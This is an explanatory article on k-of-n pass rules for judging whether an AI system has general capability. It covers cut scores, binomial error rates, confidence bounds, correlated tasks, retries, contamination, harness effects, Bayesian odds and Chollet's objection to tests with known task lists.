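# Pass rules for general AI: what success on k of n named tasks can and cannot certify

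## How a k-of-n pass rule works

Under a pass rule, a system passes a test if it succeeds on at least *k* of *n* listed tasks. People have proposed such rules to settle whether an artificial intelligence (AI) program has general capability, meaning that it can succeed across a wide range of tasks, including tasks nobody prepared it for. The listed tasks are the battery, and the wider range they represent is the task domain. The format is older than its use in AI. Michigan State University's medical school gave its third-year students six simulated patient cases and required them to reach the standard on at least four. *Documenting clinical performance problems among medical students* (Mavis, Wagner and colleagues, 2013) reports that 41 of 97 students fell short in the last year before the result counted.

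AI researchers turned to lists of tasks because they were dissatisfied with a single test. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed asking whether a person who converses with a machine in text takes it for a human being. In 2014 a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, Eugene Goostman, fooled a third of the judges in five-minute conversations. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "a parlor trick", as quoted in *Science* (You, 2015), and objected that a machine could win by dodging questions. *Beyond the Turing Test* (Marcus, Rossi and Veloso, 2016) raised a deeper objection, that intelligence has many dimensions and no one test could measure it. The three first looked for one replacement but soon turned to several. In Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus compared this to athletic prowess, which no single event measures. Language models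 have since done far better than Goostman. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) found that interrogators took GPT-4.5, when instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, for the human 73 percent of the time. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a model met a preregistered criterion for passing in Finnish. Neither result shows whether the same model could prepare a tax return or work a robot arm.

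### Five tasks and a cut of four

Suppose a committee sets five tasks and passes any system that succeeds on at least four. These are named tasks because the committee publishes their descriptions beforehand, so developers can prepare for them. Judges mark each attempt from 0 to 100. An attempt succeeds if it meets the task criterion, which here is a mark of at least 70. An imaginary system called Tern takes the test.

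| Task | Tern's mark | Result at a criterion of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a contract from Portuguese into English | 92 | Success |
| Prepare a bakery's tax return from its receipts | 74 | Success |
| Find and repair a fault in an unfamiliar program | 88 | Success |
| Draw up a month of shifts for a hospital ward | 71 | Success |
| Lay a table with a robot arm in an unfamiliar kitchen | 5 | Failure |

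Tern has four successes and passes. Let *x*ᵢ be 1 for a success on task *i* and 0 for a failure. The system passes if *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ ≥ *k*, here with *n* = 5 and *k* = 4. Five tasks have 32 possible patterns of success and failure, and six of them pass, one with success on every task and five with exactly one failure. The probability of those six patterns for a weak or strong system is a separate calculation. Once the judges have turned the marks into successes and failures, the marks no longer affect the result. Tern's 5 with the robot arm counts as a failure, just as a 69 would have, and its 71 on the hospital shifts and 92 on the contract each count as one success.

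The verdict on the same marks depends on the rule. Tern fails under a conjunctive rule, which requires success on every task (*k* = *n*), but would pass on the contract alone under a one-success rule (*k* = 1). *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* (Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger, 2015) calls the one-success rule disjunctive, and mentions credit for three of five courses as an example of the more complicated rules that universities use.

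A compensatory score is an average or a sum, so strength on one task can make up for weakness on another. Neither averaging nor the committee's rule is always stricter. Tern passes the committee's rule, but its average is 66, so it would have failed if the committee had required an average of 70. A rival with marks of 100 on three tasks and 65 on the other two averages 86 and would pass that requirement, but it fails the committee's rule because it has only three successes.

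Differences this large occur among real candidates. In *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence*, 13 trainee surgeons worked through eight stations, each a simulated operation. Nine reached the overall pass mark, and all nine still passed when the examiners also required success on at least half the stations. Only one trainee passed all eight.

Scoring rules differ in how far they let strength offset weakness, as Fourati (2025) shows for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. Fourati takes GPT-5's scores on ten broad abilities, such as mathematics, visual processing and memory, and combines them with the generalized mean. This raises each score to a power *p*, averages the results and takes the *p*-th root. At *p* = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as *p* falls, low scores weigh more heavily. GPT-5 gets 58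 percent at *p* = 1, 16 percent at *p* = 0 (the geometric mean) and 0 percent at *p* = −1 (the harmonic mean). The score drops so sharply because GPT-5 has a single zero, for storing long-term memories. That zero would make the geometric mean zero too, so the 16 percent is partly an artifact of the tiny positive number Fourati substitutes for it. A k-of-n rule is cruder than any of these means, because it completely ignores up to *n* − *k* failures, however severe, and fails any system that has more.

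### What the people who write a rule must settle

The cut in a pass rule means little apart from the list of tasks. If the committee had asked for a limerick instead of the laid table, Tern might well have had five successes. With two more robot-arm tasks in place of the contract and the faulty program, it would have had two. Some rules limit the number of failures instead. *Clinical skills assessment* (2004) describes an examination at a Brazilian medical school that students failed if they failed more than three stations. This is a k-of-n rule with *k* = *n* − 3, so adding stations without changing the wording would increase the number of successes needed. Setting aside what the added stations test, it would not make the rule more lenient in any respect.

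The task criterion can affect the result as much as the cut. Raising it from 70 to 75 would make Tern fail both the tax return and the hospital shifts, leaving it with two successes. Most tasks have no mark out of 100, so someone has to define success in words. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that develops the Claude models, recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. It gives two examples of how the definition can go wrong. Some tasks in the Terminal-Bench benchmark left out where the system should save its program, but the automatic check looked in one particular place. In a customer-service test, the model Opus 4.5 was marked as failing after it found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

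Who judges, and how a panel combines its opinions, can also change the count. Mavis and colleagues had pairs of faculty members watch recordings of 82 patient cases that students had failed, according to checklists filled in by the actors who played the patients. With the same recordings and opinions, 74 percent of the cases still counted as failures when one favorable opinion out of two was enough to pass, and 93 percent did when both had to be favorable.

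Whether a system passes can also depend on what counts as one system. A firm could combine a translator, a bookkeeping program and a repair tool behind a switch that sends each task to the right specialist. *I-athlon* (Adams, Banavar and Campbell, 2016), which proposes a battery of tests modeled on the Olympic decathlon, raises this concern about a "switch system" and suggests that each event should require a small number of abilities at once, so that no narrow specialist could handle it alone. It is unclear how much this excludes, because a switch can also select combinations of specialists. A committee that cares about the matter has to specify in the rule whether the system may contain several models and whether its version may change between tasks. The assembled product may be good enough for a buyer, but a claim that one program has general capability depends heavily on whether the same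 program completed the tasks.

The model also gets help from its harness, the software around it that controls its memory, tools and number of attempts during a test. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent of the tasks in one harness and 55.4 percent in another.

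Later measurements suggest that gaps like that are not typical. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32 percent of the variance in success, differences between models 2.7 percent, and differences between harnesses 0.3 percent. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) also reran the same harness with nothing changed, a comparison that most earlier figures lacked. On a set of hard tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13 percent of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same one. Particular pairings of model and harness still show real effects, and a badly connected harness can greatly lower a score. One harness scored 19.1 percent with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with the full one.

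A small effect on the total, though, is only slightly reassuring when the battery is short. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that changing the harness can alter which tasks a system solves without improving its overall score. These gains and losses largely cancel over several hundred tasks, but with five tasks and a cut of four, Tern fails if it loses one success and gains none.

The rule needs to specify the number of attempts and how to count them, because rerunning a task can change the outcome. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds on a task in 75 percent of single attempts has about a 42 percent chance of succeeding three times out of three, and about a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three. In human examinations, generous retries are known to let unqualified candidates pass. At Heidelberg's medical faculty, students had to pass three components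 and could repeat each one twice, and Möltner and colleagues calculated that about half of the candidates who did not meet the minimum requirements would pass. Their calculation assumes that students have the same knowledge at every attempt, which may be unfair to students but is reasonable for a fixed model that is run again.

### Preparation for the test

Contamination is the presence of test items, their answers or close copies in a model's training data. If Tern's training data included the Portuguese contract next to an English version, its 92 may reflect recall more than translation skill. A harness can also leak answers. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites a finding that an official agent for the customer-service benchmark τ-bench loaded worked examples that overlapped the benchmark's test set.

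Targeted training is training aimed at the kinds of task in the battery, whether or not it includes the test items. After reading the committee's list, Tern's developers could make up tax returns for ten thousand fictional bakeries and train the system on them. The system would see no test items, and the skill it gained might be real, but success on the bakery task would then give less reason to expect success on work the developers did not train it to do.

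A held-out task is one that the testers keep from the developer and the model until the test. McPherson (2021), in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, values batteries with held-out tasks because they test how well a system does on something new to it and to its makers. Testers can also keep only part of a task secret. For example, the committee may announce that the task is a tax return for a small business but withhold the receipts. This guards against contamination with those receipts, but the developer can still train the model specifically on small-business tax returns.

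### A record of what happened, and evidence about the rest

People use a pass in two ways. They may take it as a record that Tern met the criterion on four of five tasks, on a certain date, in a certain harness and with a certain number of attempts. Or they may take it as evidence about tasks outside the battery, such as doing a restaurant's accounts or making a school timetable. Educational testing has long made the same distinction. In *Alternative Modes of Assessment, Uniform Standards of Validity*, Messick (1994) notes that examiners sometimes assess a performance in its own right, but more often use it to assess knowledge or skill.

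A record can be wrong if a judge was careless or a person secretly helped, and inspecting the logs may correct it. Contamination does not make the record wrong, because Tern did produce an acceptable translation, whatever its source, but it undermines the inference that Tern can translate other contracts. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of two students. One cheats and succeeds without the competence being tested, while the other knows the material but fails because of anxiety. Tern's 5 with the robot arm could likewise come from a loose cable or a confusing interface. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against inferring a capacity from success on one test, or its absence from failure on one.

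The evidence has to support a claim about what a system would do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Evaluators can't observe that directly. They see particular performances, each of which draws on several abilities. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that they must infer the capability from a variety of performances, with some understanding of how it affects each of them.

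Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, distinguishes four uses of a score. It can describe results on the tasks given, measure a capability, predict results elsewhere, or inform a decision, and support for one use does not carry over to the next. If the judging is sound, Tern's four successes accurately describe its results on those tasks. Predicting how a product built on Tern will do in an accountant's office requires further evidence about the product and the office.

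The dispute over pass rules is about whether success on the listed tasks amounts to general capability. A bet can be settled without agreement on that point. For example, the bet between Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage depends on how many tasks from a list of named tasks AI manages to do.

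## What the count proves: the statistics of passing k of n

Six of the 32 possible patterns of success and failure pass the committee's five-task test. If a system has a 50 percent chance of succeeding at each task, independently of the others, all 32 patterns are equally likely and the system has a 6/32 chance of passing, or about 19 percent.

For any other chance of success *p*, the patterns are no longer equally likely. A particular pattern with *i* successes has probability *p*ⁱ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, and there are C(*n*, *i*) such patterns, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* tasks out of *n*. Adding up the passing patterns gives the binomial formula:

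P(pass) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*.

With a cut of 8 out of 10, the sum has three terms, 45*p*⁸(1 − *p*)² + 10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰. At *p* = 0.5 they add up to 56/1024, or about 5 percent. The table gives the chance of passing for this cut and the cuts next to it.

| Successes needed out of 10 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
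| 7 | 17% | 38% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 5% | 17% | 68% | 93% |
| 9 | 1% | 5% | 38% | 74% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 11% | 35% |

The formula assumes that all the tasks are equally hard for the system, but tasks on real lists vary in difficulty. A system that always succeeds on eight tasks and never on the other two averages 0.8 and passes every time, while the formula predicts that it passes 68 percent of the time. A system that always succeeds on seven and never on the other three averages 0.7 and never passes, although the formula predicts a 38 percent chance.

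### Where to put the cut

A false pass occurs when a system below the committee's standard passes, and a false failure occurs when a system that meets the standard fails. Suppose the committee wants to fail systems that succeed on 60 percent of tasks and pass those that succeed on 90 percent. With the cut at 8 out of 10, the weaker system passes 17 percent of the time and the stronger one fails 7 percent of the time. Raising the cut to 9 reduces false passes to 5 percent but raises false failures to 26 percent. Lowering it to 7 has the opposite effect. To reduce both errors, the committee needs more tasks. With the same proportional cut on 20 tasks, 16 out of 20, the weaker system passes 5 percent of the time and the stronger one fails 4 percent of the time.

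Educational testers worked on this problem in the 1970s, for tests that decide whether a student has mastered a subject. *Dichotomous decisions based on dichotomously scored items* (Mellenbergh, Koppelaar and van der Linden) used the binomial model to estimate how many students a statistics course had misclassified. Such estimates usually depend on how ability is distributed among the students, which testers rarely know. *On False-Positive and False-Negative Decisions with a Mastery Test* (Wilcox, 1979) derived upper and lower bounds on the rates of both errors, false positives and false negatives, without assuming any distribution, and showed how to use the bounds to choose a test's length.

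This mathematics does not determine what level of success a committee should call general capability. In *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*, Shepard examined the main families of methods for setting a cut score and treated them all as matters of judgment. The testing specialist Cizek defines standard setting as following a rational set of rules to arrive at a number. *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025) points out that this definition does not require a "true" cut score dividing the competent from the rest.

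In a widely used procedure named after William Angoff, judges picture a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimate that candidate's chance of success on each item. The cut is the sum of the estimates. For the five tasks in Tern's test, a panel might settle on 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, which add up to 3.8 and round to a cut of four. A system with exactly those chances would just deserve to pass, but it would fail about a third of the time.

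Other procedures start from candidates' results. George, Haque and Oyebode (2006), in *Standard setting*, compared Angoff's method with a cut one standard deviation below the class average, which passed 66 of 78 medical students. Such a cut depends on how well the class does, so it's poorly suited to a claim about what a system can do. The contrasting-groups method compares the scores of people known to be competent with those of people known not to be. Jørgensen, Konge and Subhi (2018), in *Contrasting groups' standard setting for consequences analysis in validity studies*, warn that the groups are often small because experts are scarce, and that a few unusual scores can then distort the estimated errors. General AI poses a more basic difficulty, because a committee would have little need for the test if it already had the group this method requires, a set of systems that everyone accepts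 as general.

*Assessment architecture, scoring, and evidence of quality in objective structured clinical examinations*, a review of practical examinations in dentistry, found that the choice of method materially changed which students passed. Testers should therefore report the measurement error near the cut and estimate how many examinees would get the same verdict if retested, under the professional standards quoted in *Module 22 Standard setting II Contemporary Methods* (2025). With the 8-of-10 rule, a system with *p* = 0.8 gets the same verdict on two independent tests only 56 percent of the time.

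### From a count back to a success rate

So far *p* was known and the result uncertain. After a test it is the other way round, and the committee wants to know which values of *p* are compatible with the count. A 95 percent one-sided lower bound is the value of *p* at which a result at least as good as the one observed would have a probability of exactly 5 percent. For 8 successes out of 10, this means solving

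45*p*⁸(1 − *p*)² + 10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰ = 0.05,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.49. If many committees computed their bounds this way, at least 95 percent of the bounds would lie below the true success rate. When every task succeeds the equation shrinks to *p*ⁿ = 0.05. Four out of four then gives a bound of 0.47, and ten out of ten gives 0.74.

A system that scores 8 out of 10 may succeed on only about half of such tasks, and so may a system that scores 4 out of 4. For Tern's four out of five, the bound is 0.34. To show at this level of confidence that *p* is at least 0.8, a system would need 14 successes out of 14, 21 out of 22 or 28 out of 30. To show that *p* is at least 0.9, it would need 29 out of 29.

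Reports on AI tests often use a quicker calculation, the observed rate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and checked how often the intervals contained the true rate. Intervals meant to contain it 95 percent of the time did so only 92.5 percent of the time with 100 questions, and less often on small tests. After a perfect score the standard error is zero, so the interval has no width, which implies complete certainty. For 8 out of 10 the method gives a one-sided lower bound of 0.59, well above the exact 0.49.

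The exact method errs the other way, and Bowyer and colleagues consider it too cautious. They recommend either Wilson's interval, an approximation from 1927, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every value of *p* as equally likely. For 8 out of 10, these give lower bounds of about 0.54 and 0.53. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also favors Wilson's interval for results that are either right or wrong. The exact bound still seems the better choice for a certificate, where overstating the evidence is the worse mistake. But the methods differ by only about 0.05, and the choice between them matters much less than where the tasks came from.

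### Tasks drawn by lot and tasks chosen by name

A bound on *p* describes a task domain only if the testers drew the tasks from that domain at random. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explicitly treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen "super-population" of questions, which allows an inference from the score to the underlying skill. Named tasks are not random draws, because somebody chose them, perhaps for being famous, difficult or easy to judge. Tern's four successes support no calculated claim about the rest of office work, because nobody picked the bakery's tax return at random from all office work.

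The binomial model can still apply to a fixed list if Tern's results vary from run to run, but *p* is then only its average success rate over reruns of those tasks. Wilcox (1980), in *Determining Test Length to Control for False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates*, noted that testers have to settle what *p* means before they can decide how many items they need. *p* may be the chance of answering a typical item correctly or the chance of having acquired a typical skill. Suppose one system succeeds 80 percent of the time on every task in a domain, and another always succeeds on 80 percent of the tasks and never on the others. They have the same chance of passing a test of ten tasks drawn at random. When the ten tasks are fixed, the first system's count changes from run to run but the second's doesn't, so the committee would learn nothing about the domain by rerunning the second.

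The US military faced the same choice when it built hands-on tests of job performance. A military job might have as many as 800 tasks, and a test lasting six to eight hours had room for 15 to 30. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) gives the case for letting experts choose the tasks. A random draw of so few might miss the essential parts of the job, include something too dangerous or costly to test, or produce a list that officials would reject because it didn't look like the job. But experts' choices can reflect whatever they supervised most recently, and panels in the Army and the Navy disagreed substantially about which tasks mattered. Only random sampling gives results for the whole job with a known margin of error.

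Figures in the same report can be used to check one sample of tasks chosen by experts. On average, 36 percent of Navy radio operators had performed each of the job's 124 tasks. For the 22 tasks the experts chose, the average was 60 percent. The averages of random samples of 22 would have a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the expert sample is five standard errors above the average for the whole job. The council considers a sample unrepresentative if it is more than two standard errors away. The sample was close to the whole job in importance, with an average rating of 3.54 against 3.42. But the experts had chosen the familiar tasks, so a sailor's score on them would be weaker evidence of performance on the rare ones.

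The National Research Council preferred a compromise called stratified random sampling, in which experts divide the job into its main areas and tasks are drawn at random within each area. Most of the services still let experts choose the tasks. Some proposals for testing AI do include random selection. In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) includes the rule for drawing tasks at random in the definition of a battery, and requires at least five tasks in each family of related tasks. Chojecki expects this minimum to give each family enough samples for reliable intervals. But if each result is simply a success or a failure, even five out of five gives a lower bound of only 0.55 on the success rate for that family.

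Results on chosen tasks can support conclusions about other tasks even if the chosen ones weren't drawn at random, but this requires a strong assumption. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) extends results on some batteries to a whole region of similar ones, provided that a system's performance changes only gradually from one battery to the next. How far the results extend depends on a constant that limits the rate of change, which somebody has to establish for the system in question. Training aimed at the listed tasks could make performance fall steeply just outside them.

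### Ten tasks that count as two

Random draws do not have to be independent of one another. Suppose a committee draws one skill at random, such as handling objects in a kitchen, and writes ten tasks around it. A system that is weak at this skill will fail most of them together, even if it is strong elsewhere. Let *r* be the correlation between the results on any two tasks, counting only departures from the system's own average over the domain. The variance of its success rate on *n* tasks is then

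*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

A battery of *n* tasks with correlation *r* between them carries as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent tasks. This is its effective number, which equals *n* when the tasks are independent and *r* is zero. Ten tasks correlated at 0.5 have an effective number of 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Adding more tasks of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1/*r*, which here is 2.

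Correlation between task results also makes it easier for weak systems to pass. A standard model lets a system's chance of success vary from one battery to the next around its average for the domain. For a weak system with an average of 0.5, a correlation of 0.5 raises the chance of succeeding on at least 8 of 10 tasks from 5 percent to 34 percent. The same correlation lowers that chance from 93 percent to 86 percent for a strong system with an average of 0.9. The pass rule therefore separates the two systems less well than it would with 10 independent tasks.

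Correlations of this kind are common in AI tests. Miller examined MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten language versions. Allowing for this grouping made the standard error 1.88 times the naive one. By the formula above, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, so ten versions of a problem are equivalent to about 2.8 independent questions. In DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled, so the test was equivalent to only about a thousand independent questions. Correlations between benchmark scores across many different models measure something else, because they partly reflect differences in overall ability.

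### How many tasks a verdict needs

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides the variation in scores among its sources, such as the candidate, the task, the judge and the day. Its central quantity is the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between candidates. In the simplest case, with *n* tasks, this is

σ²(candidates) / [σ²(candidates) + σ²(candidates × tasks)/*n*].

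The second variance arises because candidates are good at different things, and it also includes unexplained error. The result lies between 0 and 1, and testers often aim for 0.80.

Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, applied the theory to practical tests. Schoolchildren ran experiments to find out which paper towel soaked up the most water and what was inside a set of electrical "mystery boxes", while marines and Navy machinist's mates carried out parts of their jobs. Judges agreed so closely that one trained judge would usually have been enough. But in five sets of data, between 48 and 82 percent of the variation came from candidates doing well on one task and badly on another. Reaching 0.80 would take from 8 to 35 tasks. With five tasks, the same formula gives 0.47 for one of the science tests and 0.70 for another.

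Those figures are for ranking candidates. A pass rule compares each candidate with a fixed cut, so its results also depend on whether the tasks drawn are hard or easy. The corresponding coefficients for a single task were the same or slightly lower, between 0.09 and 0.29.

Cronbach and others later objected that part of the large effect of tasks might come from the day of testing. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* explains that children usually do each task once, so a bad day looks like a weakness at the task. There was already slight evidence of this in the original data, where 26 pupils did two tasks in May and again in October. Pupils doing consistently better at one of the tasks accounted for 32 percent of the variation, and shifts between the two dates in who did better at which task accounted for 59 percent. Testers of AI systems can separate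 the two effects by running each task several times, but reruns can't remove all the variance in the score. In an example by Miller, where the difficulty of questions is spread evenly from impossible to certain success, unlimited reruns remove two thirds of the variance. The remaining third comes from which questions the test happens to include.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* applied the theory to AI agents, using 22 benchmarks. In nine of them, the coefficient was at least 0.935 for ranking particular combinations of model and harness, but only 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the models themselves, because models differ in which harnesses suit them. Adding infinitely many tasks of the same kind would raise the coefficients for models by at most about 0.10. For Online-Mind2Web, which tests the use of websites, the coefficient would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks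 over nine benchmarks instead of one helps much more, raising the projected coefficient from about 0.44 to 0.75.

This is a reason to list different kinds of task rather than more tasks of one kind. The numbers are rough, however. With five models, four harnesses and four safety benchmarks, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.251 with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.879, which ranges from useless to very good.

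### All, most or enough on average

Educational testers generally find averaging across parts (compensatory scoring) more reliable than requiring a pass in every part (a conjunctive rule). An average is steadier because it draws on more questions than any single part does, while under a conjunctive rule one unlucky part can fail a candidate. *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* reports this advantage of compensatory scoring, but also that many health care educators still insist on a pass in every paper. They have a reason, since knowing anatomy does not make up for a dentist being unable to drill.

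Möltner and colleagues measured the reliability of the combined verdict for 147 of the Heidelberg medical students. Each of the three components had a reliability above 0.75, which testers would usually consider good. Yet the agreement between the combined verdict and the students' true standing was only 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Few students fell below the standard, and most of those were close to it, so small errors were enough to misclassify them. More than half of those who failed would have passed an equivalent set of tests.

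A k-of-n rule lies between the two, but it may contain a stricter rule inside each task. In each of Michigan State's patient cases, students had to reach the standard separately in communication, history-taking and physical examination (Mavis and colleagues). Suppose a student meets each of these requirements 90 percent of the time, independently. The student then has a 0.9³, or 73 percent, chance of passing a case and an 80 percent chance of passing at least four of the six cases, as required. If each case had only one requirement, the chance of passing at least four would be 98 percent.

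The effect grows quickly with the number of requirements. One of the bets on AI has a proof task that involves 20 mathematics papers. Suppose that success requires a correct result on all 20. A system that is right on 95 percent of papers would then succeed with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. To succeed 95 percent of the time, it would need to be right on 99.7 percent of papers. If at least 18 correct results were enough, the original system would succeed 92 percent of the time. Success on all 20 would be strong evidence about such papers, with a lower bound of 0.86 on the system's accuracy if the judges drew them at random. In the count of k of n tasks, however, it is only one success.

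### Trying again

A system with *p* = 0.5 passes the 8-of-10 rule about 5.5 percent of the time. In 20 independent attempts at the whole battery, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.055)²⁰, or about 68 percent. The same holds if 20 developers each enter one such system. An announcement that a system has passed therefore means little unless the organizers disclose how many attempts were made before it. If the rule requires 10 of 10, the chance of a lucky pass in 20 attempts falls to about 2 percent, but even a system with *p* = 0.9 fails most of its attempts.

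Allowing extra tries at each task makes the rule even easier to pass. If the system may try every task three times and keep its best result, its chance on each task rises from 0.5 to 0.875, and its chance of passing the 8-of-10 rule in a single sitting is 88 percent. Both calculations assume that the tries are independent. A system that makes the same mistake every time gains nothing from another try, and one that learns from the judges' comments may gain more than these calculations suggest.

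According to Möltner and colleagues, 17 percent of Heidelberg students below the standard would pass without repeats, and 3.5 percent of those above it would fail. With repeats, about half of the students below the standard would pass, but only 0.2 percent of those above it would fail. A medical school may accept the extra false passes to avoid ending a good student's career over one bad result. An AI developer can wait for the next test, so a certifying committee has less reason to be lenient.

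### What a pass does to the odds

A lower bound on *p* describes how well a system does, but not what kind of system it is. A committee that wants to tell general systems from narrow ones can use Bayes' theorem to revise the odds that a system is general. The odds after the result are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the system is general divided by its probability if the system is narrow.

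If general systems pass 95 percent of the time and narrow systems that nobody prepared for the test pass 5 percent of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that a system is general by 0.95/0.05, or 19. A committee that first gave the system a 20 percent chance of being general would raise that to 83 percent after a pass.

Now suppose that developers have trained narrow systems for the listed tasks, and that these systems pass 90 percent of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that a system is general by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the committee's probability from 20 percent to 21. The list, the cut and the scores may be identical in the two cases. A failure would still halve the odds, since general systems fail 5 percent of the time and trained narrow systems fail 10 percent of the time.

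Usually the committee does not know which kind of narrow system it might face. If half of narrow systems have had such training, they pass 47.5 percent of the time on average, and a pass doubles the odds that the system is general. If one in ten has, a pass multiplies the odds by 7. Even a small share of trained systems makes a pass much weaker evidence, and leaked test items lower the multiplier in the same way. Raising the pass mark helps only to the extent that it stops trained systems more often than general ones.

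Reporting only pass or fail also discards evidence that the exact count contains. If a system has either *p* = 0.9 or *p* = 0.6, learning that it passed at least 8 of 10 tasks multiplies the odds in favor of 0.9 by 5.6. Learning the exact count multiplies them by only 1.6 if the score is 8, but by 58 if it is 10.

A test result multiplies the odds that a candidate is below the standard, so the final odds also depend on the starting odds. In Heidelberg, a failure multiplied those odds by about 24, but only 2.3 percent of the students were below the standard, so just 36 percent of those who failed were actually below it. In *Toward an Integration of Theory and Method for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, Hambleton and Novick proposed using classmates' results to help set a student's starting odds, which in effect lengthens the test. For a published list of AI tasks, the most useful comparison would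 be with systems that developers trained for the list and that then failed on work outside it.

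## Can any finite list of tasks establish generality?

A developer can train a system for every task on a published list, and the system may then pass without being able to do much else. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) uses this possibility to argue against tests of skill in general. Given unlimited training data or unlimited hand-coded knowledge, a developer can bring a system to any level of skill at a task, so that level shows little about the system's ability to learn new things, which is what Chollet means by intelligence.

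We can judge people's general ability by their skills because they had to learn them. A strong chess player must have learned the game using an ability that would also have served for many other subjects. A chess program may have no such ability. Chollet's example is ANALOGY, a 1960s program by a researcher named Evans that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Evans could study how such puzzles work and write the solution into the program, so its success mostly reflected Evans's own intelligence. In Chollet's view, a longer list of tasks doesn't change this, as long as developers know every task and can practice.

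Chollet's argument assumes unlimited data and knowledge, but real developers have budgets, so it is strongest for tasks that are cheap to prepare for. Preparing a system for one board game costs little. Preparing it separately for tax returns, hospital shifts and a kitchen robot costs much more, and for a long enough list, a general system might be the cheapest way to pass. Chollet doesn't estimate how long that list would have to be. His conclusion also depends on equating intelligence with efficient learning, and a buyer who needs only the listed tasks has no reason to care how a system acquired its skill. But the argument holds for general capability, which includes success on tasks that nobody prepared for.

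That objection applies to lists known in advance, though, not to all finite lists. Chollet distinguishes tasks that are new only to the system from tasks that are also new to its developers, and recommends test batteries of the second kind. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which Chollet introduced in the same work and which has since led to ARC-AGI-3, follows this principle. Even a named task can be partly new if nobody knows in advance where the system will have to perform it. In a test proposed by Wozniak, for example, a robot must enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Chollet would credit a robot that could do this with flexibility.

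### General over which tasks?

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines AGI by nine axioms, all relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a performance measure and a resource budget. The axiom of breadth requires the system to reach a set level of performance with probability at least 1 − δ on a task drawn from the distribution, where δ is the allowed failure rate. On this definition, it makes no sense to call a system general without naming the distribution.

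The proof needs only two tasks, one that the system does well and one that it does badly. The system meets the standard for breadth under a distribution that puts all the probability on the first task, and fails under one that puts it all on the second. The proof is correct, but it is easy only because the definition lets a distribution consist of a single task. A chess program would count as broad over a distribution containing only chess. If a committee considers only distributions that spread over many kinds of work, one system may well pass under all of them, and Majumdar accepts such restrictions. So the committee must state its task domain, but may still be able to establish generality over that domain.

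Majumdar also concludes that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can destroy generality, but the proof doesn't fully support this, because tiny changes matter only for a system already at the failure limit. Suppose the standard allows failure on 10 percent of tasks and a system fails on 4 percent. To make it fail the standard, someone would have to replace more than 6 percent of the tasks with ones it fails. The same mathematics therefore guarantees the committee that the system would still meet the standard after any smaller change.

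Majumdar states a theorem that no procedure based on *n* randomly drawn tasks can decide, for every possible distribution of tasks, whether a system's failure rate is within the allowed limit with a worst-case error below one half. The hard cases are distributions that put the system just inside or just outside that limit. But if the system never fails under one distribution and fails 11 percent of the time under another, 30 random tasks from the second would expose at least one failure 97 percent of the time. A committee can therefore work with a finite sample if it tolerates some error near the cutoff, as examination boards do.

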